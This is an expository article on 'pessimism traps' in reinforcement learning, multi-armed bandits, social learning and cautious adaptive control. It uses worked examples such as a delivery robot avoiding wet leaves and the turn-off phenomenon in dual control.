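# Pessimism traps: how cautious agents stay uncertain, and how they can learn safely

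## How avoiding the unfamiliar keeps it unfamiliar

An agent is in a pessimism trap when it keeps avoiding an option because it is uncertain about it, and this avoidance prevents it from learning more. Engineers encounter this problem in robotics and in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Philosophers have used the same name for a related pattern in human lives and communities.

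Suppose a delivery robot plans its routes with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from its actions. Its engineers trained the model on driving data from a dry summer, which included no wet leaves. The route to one customer includes a shaded path that is covered in wet leaves for most of the year. The model's predictions for the path range from an ordinary crossing to a long slide, and the planning software marks down routes with such a wide spread of predictions, so the robot goes round the block. The detour takes four minutes and provides only more data about bare pavement, which the robot already had plenty of. The next morning the predictions for the leaves are just as widely spread, so the robot takes the detour again. After a year, the predictions are as uncertain as they were at the start, and nobody has found out whether the robot could have driven over the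 leaves.

The loop has four steps:

1. The agent has too little data about an option.
2. Its uncertainty about that option is therefore high.
3. Because of the uncertainty, it avoids the option.
4. Avoiding the option produces no new data about it, which leads back to the first step.

*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a robot that learns from past data and then collects more. According to the paper, the pessimism that made the robot safe "severely paralyzes the agent's ability to explore", and keeping it strictly inside well-understood regions "halts data collection". In one example, a point robot has to cross a plane containing one patch where its simulator is unreliable. The pessimistic version goes around the patch and reaches the goal without learning anything about what lies inside.

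### The vocabulary

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes the standard agent, which observes a state (for the robot, camera images and a position), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. The agent explores when it acts partly to learn, even though immediate results may be worse, and exploits when it repeats what already works.

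Offline learning uses a fixed set of past data, while online learning uses data that the agent gathers by acting. As Steier points out, an offline learner cannot extend what its data cover, so it loses no information by being pessimistic about the gaps. Pessimism begins to limit what can be learned when the finished policy is deployed and its actions generate the next data set.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from irreducible randomness, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), a study of off-road robots, gives examples of both. Two patches of vegetation may look identical to a robot's sensors yet grip its wheels differently, and more data won't let the robot tell them apart. That uncertainty is aleatoric. When the robot meets terrain unlike anything in its training set, its uncertainty is epistemic. The same option can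 involve both kinds. If one in fifty crossings over leaves ends in a wheelspin, the robot may never be able to predict which one, but it can learn the rate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the shrinking error bar on a rate as epistemic and the randomness of each event as aleatoric.

Pessimism means choosing options by a low estimate of their value, which gets lower as epistemic uncertainty rises. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that chooses this way. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95 percent, and follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. An optimistic agent uses the best case instead of the worst,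 so it tries unfamiliar options.

Suppose the robot has two world models left, each with probability one half (the numbers here are invented). In one, the robot grips well on the leaves and the path is worth 0.9. In the other, it slides about and arrives late, and the path is worth 0.4. The detour is worth 0.6 in both. The pessimist compares the path's lower value, 0.4, with 0.6 and takes the detour. The optimist compares the higher value, 0.9, with 0.6, crosses the leaves, and comes back with evidence that favours one model over the other. What the pessimist sees on the detour fits both models equally well, so the probabilities don't change and it faces the same choice tomorrow.

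### What must hold for the loop to close

Avoiding something keeps it unfamiliar only if the agent's own actions control what it observes. A person who carries an umbrella every day still finds out how often it rains, because the rain falls either way. But many ground robots learn what they can cross by treating the terrain they have already crossed as a positive example, a practice that *FLINT* (2026) reviews. *ScaTE* (2022) attributes the resulting epistemic uncertainty to having data only from ground the vehicle has driven over.

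*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) gives a formula for how the training data depends on a fast predictor that decides which proposed interactions go ahead. An interaction *i* makes up a share of the data proportional to p(*i*) × e(*i*), where p(*i*) is the probability that it is proposed and e(*i*) is the probability that the predictor allows it. If the predictor gives an interaction a low score, e(*i*) is low. In the worst case e(*i*) is zero, so the outcome never appears in the data and the score is never corrected. Designers can compensate for a low e(*i*) by weighting each observation by 1/e(*i*), but only if e(*i*) is above zero, because otherwise there are no observations to weight.

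The trap also requires the agent to count uncertainty against the action. In the example above, an agent that used the plain average would value the leaves at 0.65 and cross. Such an agent can still get stuck if a few unlucky early trials lower an option's average, but the cause is then a wrong estimate rather than uncertainty.

But the agent bases its decision on a measure of its uncertainty, and that measure can be wrong. One common measure is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that under some training regimes this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty doesn't change. A robot with that fault would escape the loop by driving onto the leaves, but only because its confidence was unfounded.

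Finally, the agent stays uncertain only if it gets no information from another source. An engineer could steer the robot across the leaves by remote control. *FLINT* describes a system called Wild Visual Navigation, which extends the labels from a short demonstration of this kind to ground that looks similar. Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, a human or trusted policy that sometimes acts on its behalf, because pessimism discourages exploration. A second robot with a less cautious policy could also share its data.

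The least obvious way to learn about the unfamiliar is to generalize from familiar experience, and Young shows that this can fail completely. In Young's example, all the data come from a familiar region, where every observation is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, also set by a fair coin, determines what happens in a second, unfamiliar region. The familiar data contain no information about that bit, so uncertainty about the unfamiliar region stays at log 2, or one bit, however many familiar observations the agent makes. A single observation in the unfamiliar region reduces it to zero.

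Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would reduce, but more data of the same kind may not reduce it at all. The definition holds only if "more data" includes data from the situations the agent is uncertain about, which a cautious agent does not collect.

Young's two regions have nothing in common by design, but real surfaces are seldom so unrelated. A robot that has driven on wet tiles and loose gravel has probably learned something that applies to wet leaves. How much avoiding a surface keeps it unfamiliar therefore depends on how much the model can carry over from other surfaces, which varies with the model and the ground.

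### Why designers want pessimism anyway

Optimism is risky too, because learned models err most where their data are thin, and a planner that searches for the best predicted result will tend to pick options whose predictions are better than the real outcomes.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, considers the simplest case, a choice among options with noisy payoffs where some options appear only a few times in the data. An agent that picks the option with the highest observed average may choose a bad one that got lucky in a few trials over a good, well-tested one. Ranking options by a lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which an option's true value probably lies, guards against this.

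World models can also wrongly predict safe outcomes in situations missing from their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simple simulated car that had to keep out of two forbidden areas. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of the two. When the model simulated a drive into that area, the car teleported out of it and into a safe state. A safety system that relied on this model would rate the drive as harmless. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that a policy trained inside such a model can exploit the model's errors and overestimate its own safety. *ScaTE* warns that a vehicle outdoors may likewise rate unfamiliar kinds of bumps, bushes or gravel as highly passable.

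Seo and colleagues respond by treating any imagined state whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a failure, equivalent to a crash. This is a sensible fix for a model that predicts escapes that don't exist. But it also makes the robot steer away from unfamiliar states whatever they contain, which is the third step of the loop.

Field results give some support to caution. Cai and colleagues found that avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate in simulation and reduced the number of human interventions on real robots. They suggest the rule works better than one might expect because people avoid collecting data at cliff edges and in collisions, so a gap in the data is sometimes itself a sign of danger. *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (2022) found that a stricter threshold for avoiding unfamiliar ground brought more runs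 to the goal but made them take longer, because there was more ground to go around. These measurements cover success and travel time over a set of runs, but not what the robot would have gained over the following year by learning which of the avoided patches were safe to cross.

### Reasonable caution and slow learning

Avoidance is a trap only if the avoided option is in fact acceptable. If the leaves hide a broken kerb that would tip the robot over, the robot was right to take the detour all year, even though it didn't know about the kerb. The unreliable patch in Roknilamouki and colleagues' illustration may contain outcomes from which the robot cannot recover, so the detour round it could be either a trap or sensible.

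An agent cannot tell from its own records whether the option it avoids is safe. A robot that always goes round the leaves collects the same data whether or not they are safe. Young's hidden bit is a simpler example of the same problem. Saying that a system is in a pessimism trap is therefore a claim about the world as well as the system, and it requires evidence from somewhere the system has not been. An engineer with a remote control may be able to collect that evidence in ten minutes. Where a mistake would be fatal, there may be no way to collect it at an acceptable risk.

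The uncertainty must also persist. An agent that occasionally visits the unfamiliar region, by accident or because the wind has blown the leaves across its usual route, will slowly learn about it. Young calculates how slowly, assuming that a share η of all observations fall in the unfamiliar region and that each of those misleads with probability ε. For any η above zero, the uncertainty eventually shrinks towards zero. But at least a quarter of it must remain as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is no more than one half, where n is the total number of observations, so the number needed grows as 1/η.

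Suppose one observation in ten misleads, and the robot makes one trip a day and crosses leaves on one trip in a thousand. The formula then guarantees that at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 781 trips, or over two years. If the robot crosses leaves on only one trip in ten thousand, the same holds after about 7,800 trips, or 21 years. For a robot that its owner will scrap after five years, a low enough rate of accidental visits is in practice a trap, even though it is mathematically distinct from a rate of zero.

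### The social sense of the term

The philosopher Jennifer Morton used the term "pessimism trap" in 2022 for cases where people with poor odds of success choose modest aims over ambitious ones, and so add to the evidence that people in their position do not succeed. She was mainly concerned with poverty and discrimination, where the evidence for pessimism can be good enough to make that choice rational. But *Adaptive Algorithmic Interventions for Escaping Pessimism Traps in Dynamic Sequential Decisions* (Diana, Tolbert and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example of hers that involves only one person, a man who gives up exercising because he thinks he lacks the discipline, and thereby confirms that he lacks it. His case resembles the robot's, except that quitting gives him new evidence against himself and so strengthens his belief, while the robot's uncertainty stays the same.

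*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025), the later version of that work, describes a trap in which members of a community copy one another's poor choices. It models this as an information cascade, where people choose in turn between two actions, one of which is better for everybody. Each person sees what earlier people chose and has a private signal that is right more than half the time. Once one action leads by two choices, the next person does best to follow the majority whatever her own signal indicates, and so does everyone after her. If signals are right 60 percent of the time, the community ends up in the wrong cascade with a probability of about 31 percent. In simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 members, group size made very little difference.

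In both mechanisms, nobody gets feedback on the option not taken, but they otherwise differ a good deal. The people in the cascade maximize expected reward and are not averse to uncertainty, and Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the risk of the ambitious choice. The community also has plenty of evidence in its members' private signals, most of which are correct if the group is large, but the cascade keeps those signals from showing in what people do.

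Blum and colleagues therefore propose a subsidy just large enough to persuade people whose own signal already favours the better action to take it, so that their choices become informative again. A larger payment fails because later members attribute the choice to the money and revert once it stops. This kind of subsidy would not help the delivery robot, which has no private evidence about wet leaves to reveal.

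## Why an underrated option is never tried again

The simplest setting in which an agent can get stuck this way is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. An agent faces K options, or "arms", each of which gives random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. In every round, the agent picks one option and sees its reward, but learns nothing directly about the others. Its choice affects later rounds only through what it learns.

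Theorists score the agent by its regret, which is the gap between the average payoffs of the best option and the option it chose, summed over all rounds. Regret grows more and more slowly if the agent finds the best option, but in proportion to the number of rounds if it gets stuck on a worse one.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a bandit agent that starts with past data and then continues by making its own choices. For each option they take the average payoff so far and put a margin on either side of it. After n observations of the option, the margin is

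√( log(K/δ) / 2n ),

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability of error that the designer accepts. The average minus the margin is the lower confidence bound, and the average plus the margin is the upper confidence bound. At any one moment, the probability that some option's true average lies below its lower bound is at most δ, and the same goes for the upper bounds. Four times as many observations halve the margin. The pessimist picks the option with the highest lower bound and the optimist picks the one with the highest upper bound.

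### A familiar option and a barely tested one

Suppose there are two options that either succeed or fail, and δ is 0.05.

| Option | Successes | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1.43 |

No success rate can exceed 1, so the upper bound of 1.43 only means that four observations leave every high rate possible.

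The pessimist takes the familiar option because its lower bound is 0.36, while the other option's is 0.07. It now has 101 observations of the familiar option, but the other's record is still three out of four. Sentenac and colleagues define the lower bound as the highest value it has reached so far, so it can never fall. Whichever option the pessimist picks first therefore stays ahead and is picked every time. If the bound could fall, a long run of failures could bring the familiar option's below 0.07, but an option with a true success rate of one half will almost never fail that badly.

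Thirteen observations in total would raise the unfamiliar option's lower bound above 0.36 if its average stayed at 0.75. But the familiar option's lower bound rises towards 0.5 as the agent keeps using it, so the unfamiliar option needs about 30 observations for its bound to stay higher permanently. It has only four, and the pessimistic agent never tries it again to gather the other 26.

Better luck in the early trials would not have helped, because even four successes out of four would give a lower bound of 0.32, which is still under 0.36. Pessimism in effect sets a minimum sample size here, which the agent never reaches.

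The optimist compares 1.43 with 0.64 and tries the unfamiliar option. If that option's true rate is 0.3, this is a mistake. Provided further tries succeed at about that rate, the option's upper bound drops below 0.5 after 59 of them, by which time the optimist has lost about 12 successes. If the true rate is 0.75, the pessimist is making the mistake. It loses a quarter of a success in every round, which adds up to 250 over a thousand rounds and keeps growing.

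### Why overestimates get corrected

Theorists call an agent greedy if it ignores the margins and picks the option with the highest average. With the data above, it would choose the unfamiliar option. But if that option had succeeded only once in its four trials, the greedy agent would never choose it again. An option with a true success rate of 0.75 succeeds at most once in four trials about 5 percent of the time.

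*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options, whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. A greedy agent starts by trying each option once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, the good option fails and the bad one succeeds. The good option then has an average of zero. The bad option's average can fall but never reach zero, so the agent keeps choosing the bad option.

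If early luck makes an option look too good, the agent keeps choosing it, and the new payoffs pull the average down towards the truth. But an underestimate can survive, because the agent avoids the option and gets no new payoffs to correct the average. Psychologists call the human version of this asymmetry the hot stove effect.

The pessimist has the same problem, but worse. Its margin makes it underrate every option with little data, even without bad luck.

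### How often a whole population gets stuck

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this kind of failure. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. Nobody hides information, unlike in Blum and colleagues' cascade, but the population can still fail because nobody wants to try a product for the benefit of later customers.

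Each customer judges a product by some number within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the number of reviews. Customers with η = 0 use the average itself, and a larger η allows more optimism or pessimism. The margins in the two-option example correspond to an η of about 1.84.

If the two products are close in quality, relative to the number of initial reviews, the probability that no customer ever chooses the better one is at least e^(−O(η)) times a factor that falls slowly as the number of initial reviews rises. Here O(η) stands for at most a constant multiple of η. This lower bound does not depend on the number of customers, so expected regret grows in proportion to that number. To avoid this, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of customers, as it does in UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm.

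The proof combines two chance events. The better product starts with unusually poor reviews, and the worse product's average never falls below a certain level. Each event has a probability above zero, and reviews of different products are independent, so the probability that both happen is also above zero. When both happen, the worse product always looks better, so nobody collects the reviews that would correct the better product's bad start.

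Banihashem and colleagues find that the level of pessimism hardly matters, whether it is mild or extreme, and even if it differs between customers. When the products are close in quality, the probability of failure is at least of the order of 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial reviews of each product. This lower bound no longer includes the factor e^(−O(η)) and is the same as for customers who go by the plain average.

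An optimist adds a bonus to the neglected product, so everyone ignores it only if its early reviews are bad enough to cancel the bonus. A pessimist subtracts a penalty, which starts out the same for both products because both have N₀ reviews, then shrinks only for the product that people buy. Any lasting lead in average reviews is therefore enough for the worse product to shut out the better one.

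The theorem assumes equal initial data on both options, whereas the pessimist in the example is certain to stay stuck because its data are so lopsided. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.75 and the example's η, the theorem also requires roughly 1,900 initial observations of each option. A companion theorem covers smaller samples, but it guarantees only that few customers choose the better product. These results establish that failure has a positive probability, but they are a poor basis for estimating that probability.

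Even a few optimists have a large effect. If each customer is optimistic with probability q and the rest behave in any way that η allows, regret has two parts. One grows with the number of customers but includes a factor that shrinks exponentially in η. The other is of order η/q for a given gap in quality and doesn't grow with the number of customers. If one customer in a hundred is an optimist, learning still happens, but it takes about a hundred times as long as if all were. The optimists try the better product often enough to make its reviews reliable, and then even pessimists choose it, but only because everyone reads the same reviews.

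### Decoys

So far, the agent has learned nothing about one option by observing another. When options are related, experience with familiar ones can correct an underestimate of another, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this is enough for a greedy agent to escape the trap. Their agent knows a set of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average payoff to every option. In each round, it finds the function that best fits its data and takes the option with the highest average payoff under that function.

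A decoy can trap this agent. It is a false reward function that ranks a suboptimal option first but predicts that option's payoff exactly. Once the agent has settled on that option, it sees the payoffs the decoy predicts, so it has no reason to doubt the decoy.

In the two-option example, the true rates might be 0.5 for the familiar option and 0.75 for the unfamiliar one. A function with rates of 0.5 and 0.3 is then a decoy, because an agent that takes only the familiar option sees a rate of 0.5 under either function. But if the agent knows that the two rates add up to 1.25, a rate of 0.5 for the familiar option implies 0.75 for the other, and no decoy exists. This knowledge would also lead the pessimist to try the unfamiliar option. The familiar option's rate is at most 0.64, so the unfamiliar option's rate is at least 0.61, which is above the 0.36 it has to beat.

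Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of reward functions, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy, whatever data it starts from. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with a single observation of each option, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's option for ever. They acknowledge that this probability may be very small, but it is enough to make expected regret grow in proportion to time.

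Knowing how options are related often does not remove the decoys. Suppose each option is a setting of two switches, each +1 or −1, and the agent knows that the payoff is a weighted sum of the two but does not know the weights. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so the best setting has both switches at +1 and pays 0.9. An agent that has settled on +1 and −1 receives 0.3. Weights of 0.2 and −0.1 would also give this payoff, and under them the current setting is the best of the four, so the agent stays with it.

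Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys exist in almost all problems of this linear kind, and in almost all problems where the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. In the second case, one can imagine payoffs that peak at nearly any inferior option and fall away on all sides. The agent would have to try distant options to find out that the real payoffs don't follow this pattern.

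### Agents that explore for a while

The customers in the review model make one choice each, so they gain nothing by experimenting. An agent with several choices has a reason to explore, because it can use what it learns in later choices. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether this incentive is enough to prevent failure. Each of their agents controls a short episode of m rounds, sees everything that earlier agents saw, and chooses the plan that is best for itself. It can skip a round, and choosing an option instead subtracts a small amount from its reward. One motivating example is people who try several prompts on an AI system and share what worked.

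Failure is still typical. For any fixed episode length, there is a positive probability that one option is clearly better but agents choose it only a limited number of times. Expected regret again grows in proportion to time. This holds whether an agent cares about the sum of its payoffs, the best payoff or the worst.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent with m rounds in its episode won't begin with an option that would still look worse than the familiar one after m − 1 further successes in a row. Suppose the familiar option is known to succeed half the time, and agents start out considering every success rate of the other option equally likely. After five straight failures, four successes would raise the estimate only to 5/11, so an agent with five rounds won't begin with the other option. If that option's true success rate is 0.75, the probability of five straight failures is about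 one in a thousand. For agents with only two rounds, two straight failures are enough, and the probability of that is one in sixteen.

Longer episodes therefore help in this illustration, and the paper's lower bound on the probability of failure also falls exponentially with m. It is still an open question how the actual probability of failure depends on episode length. The main results cover two options, and an extension covers cases where two options initially look much better than the rest.

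However, agents do learn if they cannot skip, care only about their best payoff, and break ties at random. An agent that succeeds in its first round has nothing left to gain or lose, so it chooses at random and sometimes tries the other option.

### When greedy choice succeeds

Greedy choice also does well when many options are nearly as good as the best. A greedy agent does badly only if bad luck makes it give up on all of them, which becomes unlikely as their number grows. In the regret bound that Jedor and colleagues derive for T rounds, this event contributes T × exp(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of options within ε of the best. With a thousand options within 0.1 of the best, this term is less than 1 percent of T.

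Other terms in the bound grow with the total number of options, so the paper suggests giving the agent a random subset. For 10,000 rounds with average payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formula gives a subset of about 610 options. In one setting with a continuous range of options, the paper's guarantee for the greedy agent is better than that of a standard near-optimal algorithm for up to about 12,000 rounds.

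None of this applies to a pessimist with one well-tested option. If it had a thousand alternatives with four observations each, none could beat the familiar option, even with a perfect record. Adding options widens the margins, because K appears in the formula.

Changing circumstances can also replace exploration. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice, and the payoff depends on both the situation and the choice. Slivkins and colleagues show that no decoy exists if payoffs are linear in the description and the descriptions vary enough. Whatever policy the agent follows, it observes the effect of every feature as situations change, so it can work out the payoffs of options it hasn't taken. Very small variations are enough in principle. But the result depends on linearity, and decoys are common again if the agent knows only that similar situations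 and options have similar payoffs.

Jedor and colleagues doubt that situations vary enough in many practical applications, but they cite a large empirical comparison of contextual bandit algorithms in which the greedy one came a close second.

### Short horizons and long ones

Exploration is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain for the agent to use what it learns. In an invented example, a familiar option succeeds half the time. A new one has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding 75 percent of the time, and otherwise succeeds 30 percent of the time. The agent needs 20 tries to find out which. If the new option is bad, the agent loses four successes during those tries, so the expected loss is 3.6. If it is good, the agent gains a quarter of a success per round, so the expected gain is 0.025 per round. The expected gain equals the expected loss at 144 rounds. With 50 rounds left, the agent should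 stay with the familiar option. With 1,000, it can expect about 21 more successes if it tries the new one.

Sentenac and colleagues make the comparison without assuming such probabilities. They measure regret against the best option and against the logging policy, which produced the past data. In the two-option example, the logging policy took the familiar option 100 times out of 104.

For a single round, pessimism and optimism have equally good worst-case guarantees against the best option, up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism is safer when the comparison is with the logging policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its possible shortfall in the example is about 0.12, while the optimist's is 0.5 because the optimist picks the option with the least data. Over long horizons, optimism has the better guarantee against the best option, since its worst-case regret grows with √T while the pessimist's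 grows in proportion to T.

The advantage of pessimism therefore depends on the data as well as the horizon. When past data cover all options equally, optimism does at least as well at every horizon. Pessimism does better when the horizon is short and the data cover some options much more than others, as they do in any system with an established routine.

An agent often doesn't know how long it will be in use, so Sentenac and colleagues designed an algorithm, OTO, that moves from the lower bound to the upper bound as rounds go by. It keeps an exploration budget. In each round it makes the optimist's choice if the budget is above zero and the pessimist's choice otherwise. The budget works as follows:

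1. The algorithm sets a benchmark slightly below the best lower bound at the start. A parameter α controls how far below. With α = 0.1, the benchmark in the example is 0.333, which is 0.031 below the familiar option's 0.364.
2. Every pessimistic round adds 0.031 to the budget. The algorithm also counts in advance what it would earn by being pessimistic in all the remaining rounds.
3. Every optimistic round changes the budget by the chosen option's lower bound minus the benchmark. For the unfamiliar option this is initially 0.071 − 0.333, a charge of 0.262.

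An agent that knows it has nine rounds never tries the unfamiliar option, because the other eight rounds can earn only 0.251. With ten rounds, the other nine can earn 0.282, which is enough for the agent to try the option at once. With 100 rounds, it can try the option ten times even if the option's lower bound never rises. If the option's average stays at 0.75, seven tries lift its lower bound above the benchmark, and from then on the option adds to the budget.

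When the horizon is unknown, OTO starts by assuming a horizon of two rounds and doubles it each time that horizon is reached. In the example, it acts pessimistically for eight rounds and first tries the unfamiliar option in the ninth. If the option's lower bound never rises, OTO allows one try in the first 16 rounds, three in the first 32 and six in the first 64. These figures are for a δ fixed at 0.05 for simplicity. The probability of error adds up over rounds, so a long run needs a much smaller δ, which widens the margins and delays the first try.

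With α at zero, OTO never explores and is identical to the pessimist. With a larger α it behaves more like the optimist, and values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments. Its guarantee against the logging policy is nearly as good as the pessimist's. Against the best option, its guarantee is weaker than the optimist's by a roughly fixed number of successes, because of its caution. In the example with α = 0.1, the formula puts that number at about 2,800, so the guarantee is of little use until the agent has run for many thousands of rounds.

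The budget also treats a bad try as lost reward that later rounds can make up. That is true of a slot machine, but a delivery robot that tips over on a broken kerb may not get another try.

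## Controllers that weaken their own signals

A bandit agent either tries an option or doesn't, but many machines choose how strongly to act, for example how far to open a valve or turn a rudder, so they can be more or less cautious. A controller that is uncertain what its signal does sends a weaker one. The response to a weak signal is hard to tell from noise, so the uncertainty stays or grows, and the next signal may be weaker still. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name that goes back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), a report from the Lund Institute of Technology.

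The theory behind it is about a decade older. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that any signal sent to a poorly understood system both steers the system and, through the response, reveals information about it. Choosing signals with both effects in mind is called dual control. The two aims conflict. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, describes it as a paradox that good control requires small signals while good estimation requires large ones.

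### The cautious control law

In the simplest plant (the engineers' word for the system under control), the controller sends a signal u and observes an output y = b·u + noise. It wants y to be close to a target w. The gain b is the change in output per unit of signal, and the controller has only an estimate of it, b̂, with variance p. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared distance from the target is

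(b̂u − w)² + pu² + σ².

The first term is the error that would remain if the estimate were exact. The second comes from the uncertainty about b and grows as the signal gets stronger.

A controller that ignores the second term sends w/b̂, as if the estimate were the truth. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. The cautious controller minimizes the whole expression. Its derivative with respect to u is 2b̂(b̂u − w) + 2pu, and setting that to zero gives

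u = b̂w / (b̂² + p).

This is the certainty-equivalence signal multiplied by b̂²/(b̂² + p), a factor that shrinks as p grows. Ritschel gives the general law, which adds terms for plants whose output also depends on earlier signals and outputs.

The controller doesn't use a lower confidence bound. It scores actions by a plain average, which would have been enough to get the delivery robot across the leaves. But it averages squared errors, so uncertainty still counts against an action, and a strong signal that might overshoot badly scores poorly.

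### A worked example

To illustrate how the law affects learning, suppose w = 1, σ² = 1, and the controller starts with b̂ = 0.5 and p = 1. Each observation adds u²/σ² to 1/p, so doubling the signal's strength quadruples the information it provides.

| Controller | Signal | Expected squared error | p after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
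| Certainty equivalence | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The certainty-equivalence controller learns quickly, but its first step is far worse than doing nothing. Caution is the right choice if only this step matters.

For later steps, the calculation holds b̂ at 0.5, although a real estimate would change with every observation. If b is constant, the cautious controller's uncertainty keeps falling. p first drops below 0.2 after nine observations, and over that time the signal grows from 0.4 to nearly 1.2.

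Now suppose b drifts, changing at each step by a random amount with variance 0.3. The first observation cuts p to 0.86, but the drift then raises it to 1.16. The second signal is therefore only 0.35, and the controller learns less from it than from the first. The signal falls to 0.19 after ten observations and to about 0.05 after a hundred.

Nothing in the law stops this decline. However large p becomes, one observation can never reduce it by more than b̂²w²/σ². That limit is 0.25 here, and the drift adds 0.3 each time, so p keeps growing. With a drift variance of 0.1, the observations would offset the drift, and the signal would rise and settle at about 0.61.

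Graded caution therefore slows learning when the parameter is constant and can stop it when the parameter drifts. Ritschel likewise recommends the cautious controller for parameters that are constant or nearly so, and calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. He adds that turn-off usually happens when the gain or the signal is small. This fits the limit above, which shrinks with the square of both b̂ and w.

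### Turn-off with a constant parameter

In practice, slow learning can be hard to distinguish from learning that has stopped. If b̂ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, one observation reduces p by at most 0.0025, so reducing p from 1 to 0.5 takes at least 200 observations, even with no drift.

*Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) describes this problem in a model of helicopter vibration. Higher harmonic control reduces vibration through small, fast changes in the pitch of the rotor blades. Although the model was a simplified linear relation between those inputs and the vibration, with constant parameters unknown to the controller, the cautious controller turned off in many instances. A dual controller avoided both this and "bursts", the sudden swings that can follow a quiet spell. In simulation, it did better than both the cautious controller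 and certainty equivalence. *Dual adaptive control* (Mookerjee, 1988), a report for NASA, adds that the cautious controller's estimates converged slowly. *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration* found that cautious control can leave unacceptable vibration. All three relied on simulation, so they don't establish how often a controller would turn off in flight.

A smaller example comes from a paper that Bar-Shalom wrote with Molusis and Mookerjee, included in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985). The plant has one unknown gain and a constant offset of 1, which the controller has to cancel. The estimate of the gain is 0.05 and its variance is 0.5. The cautious signal is −0.1, which barely reduces the error in either of two steps, and drift raises the variance to 0.575. A dual controller that plans for both steps sends about −0.6.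 By the formula for expected error, leaving out the noise, this makes the first step about 12 percent worse than sending nothing. In return, the error in the second step is 44 percent of what it would be without control, according to the paper's approximation.

The same paper compares the controllers over 100 simulated runs of 40 steps each. These are the average costs, where lower is better:

| Gain | Noise variance | Cautious | Dual |
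|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.069 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.142 |
| Drifting | 0.01 | 0.475 | 0.458 |
| Drifting | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.514 |

Probing helped more when the gain was constant than when it drifted, even though caution is supposed to be adequate for a constant gain. One likely reason is that knowledge of a constant gain stays accurate for the rest of the run, while knowledge of a drifting gain goes out of date. The drifting gain in these runs also shrank by a tenth at each step before the random change was added, so uncertainty about it stayed bounded, whereas in the worked example it grows without limit.

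### Why the exact solution is rarely computable

An ideal dual controller minimizes the total expected error over all the remaining steps. In the last step, it behaves exactly like the cautious controller because learning can no longer reduce later errors. In the step before, it weighs the immediate error against the error in the last step, which depends on the values of b̂ and p that result from the current signal. Dynamic programming works backwards in this way to the first step.

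These calculations have no general formula for a solution, so a computer has to tabulate the best signal for every state of knowledge the controller might reach. With one unknown parameter, the table covers every combination of b̂ and p, and 100 values of each give 10,000 entries per step. Three unknown parameters have three estimates, three variances and three covariances. At 100 values each, the table has 10¹⁸ entries per step, not counting the state of the plant.

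Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes the optimal solution as fairly easy to characterize but computationally demanding. *Dual Model Predictive Control (DMPC)*, an overview of more recent work, reports exact solutions only for very small systems with one parameter, though standard optimization methods can now solve approximate versions efficiently.

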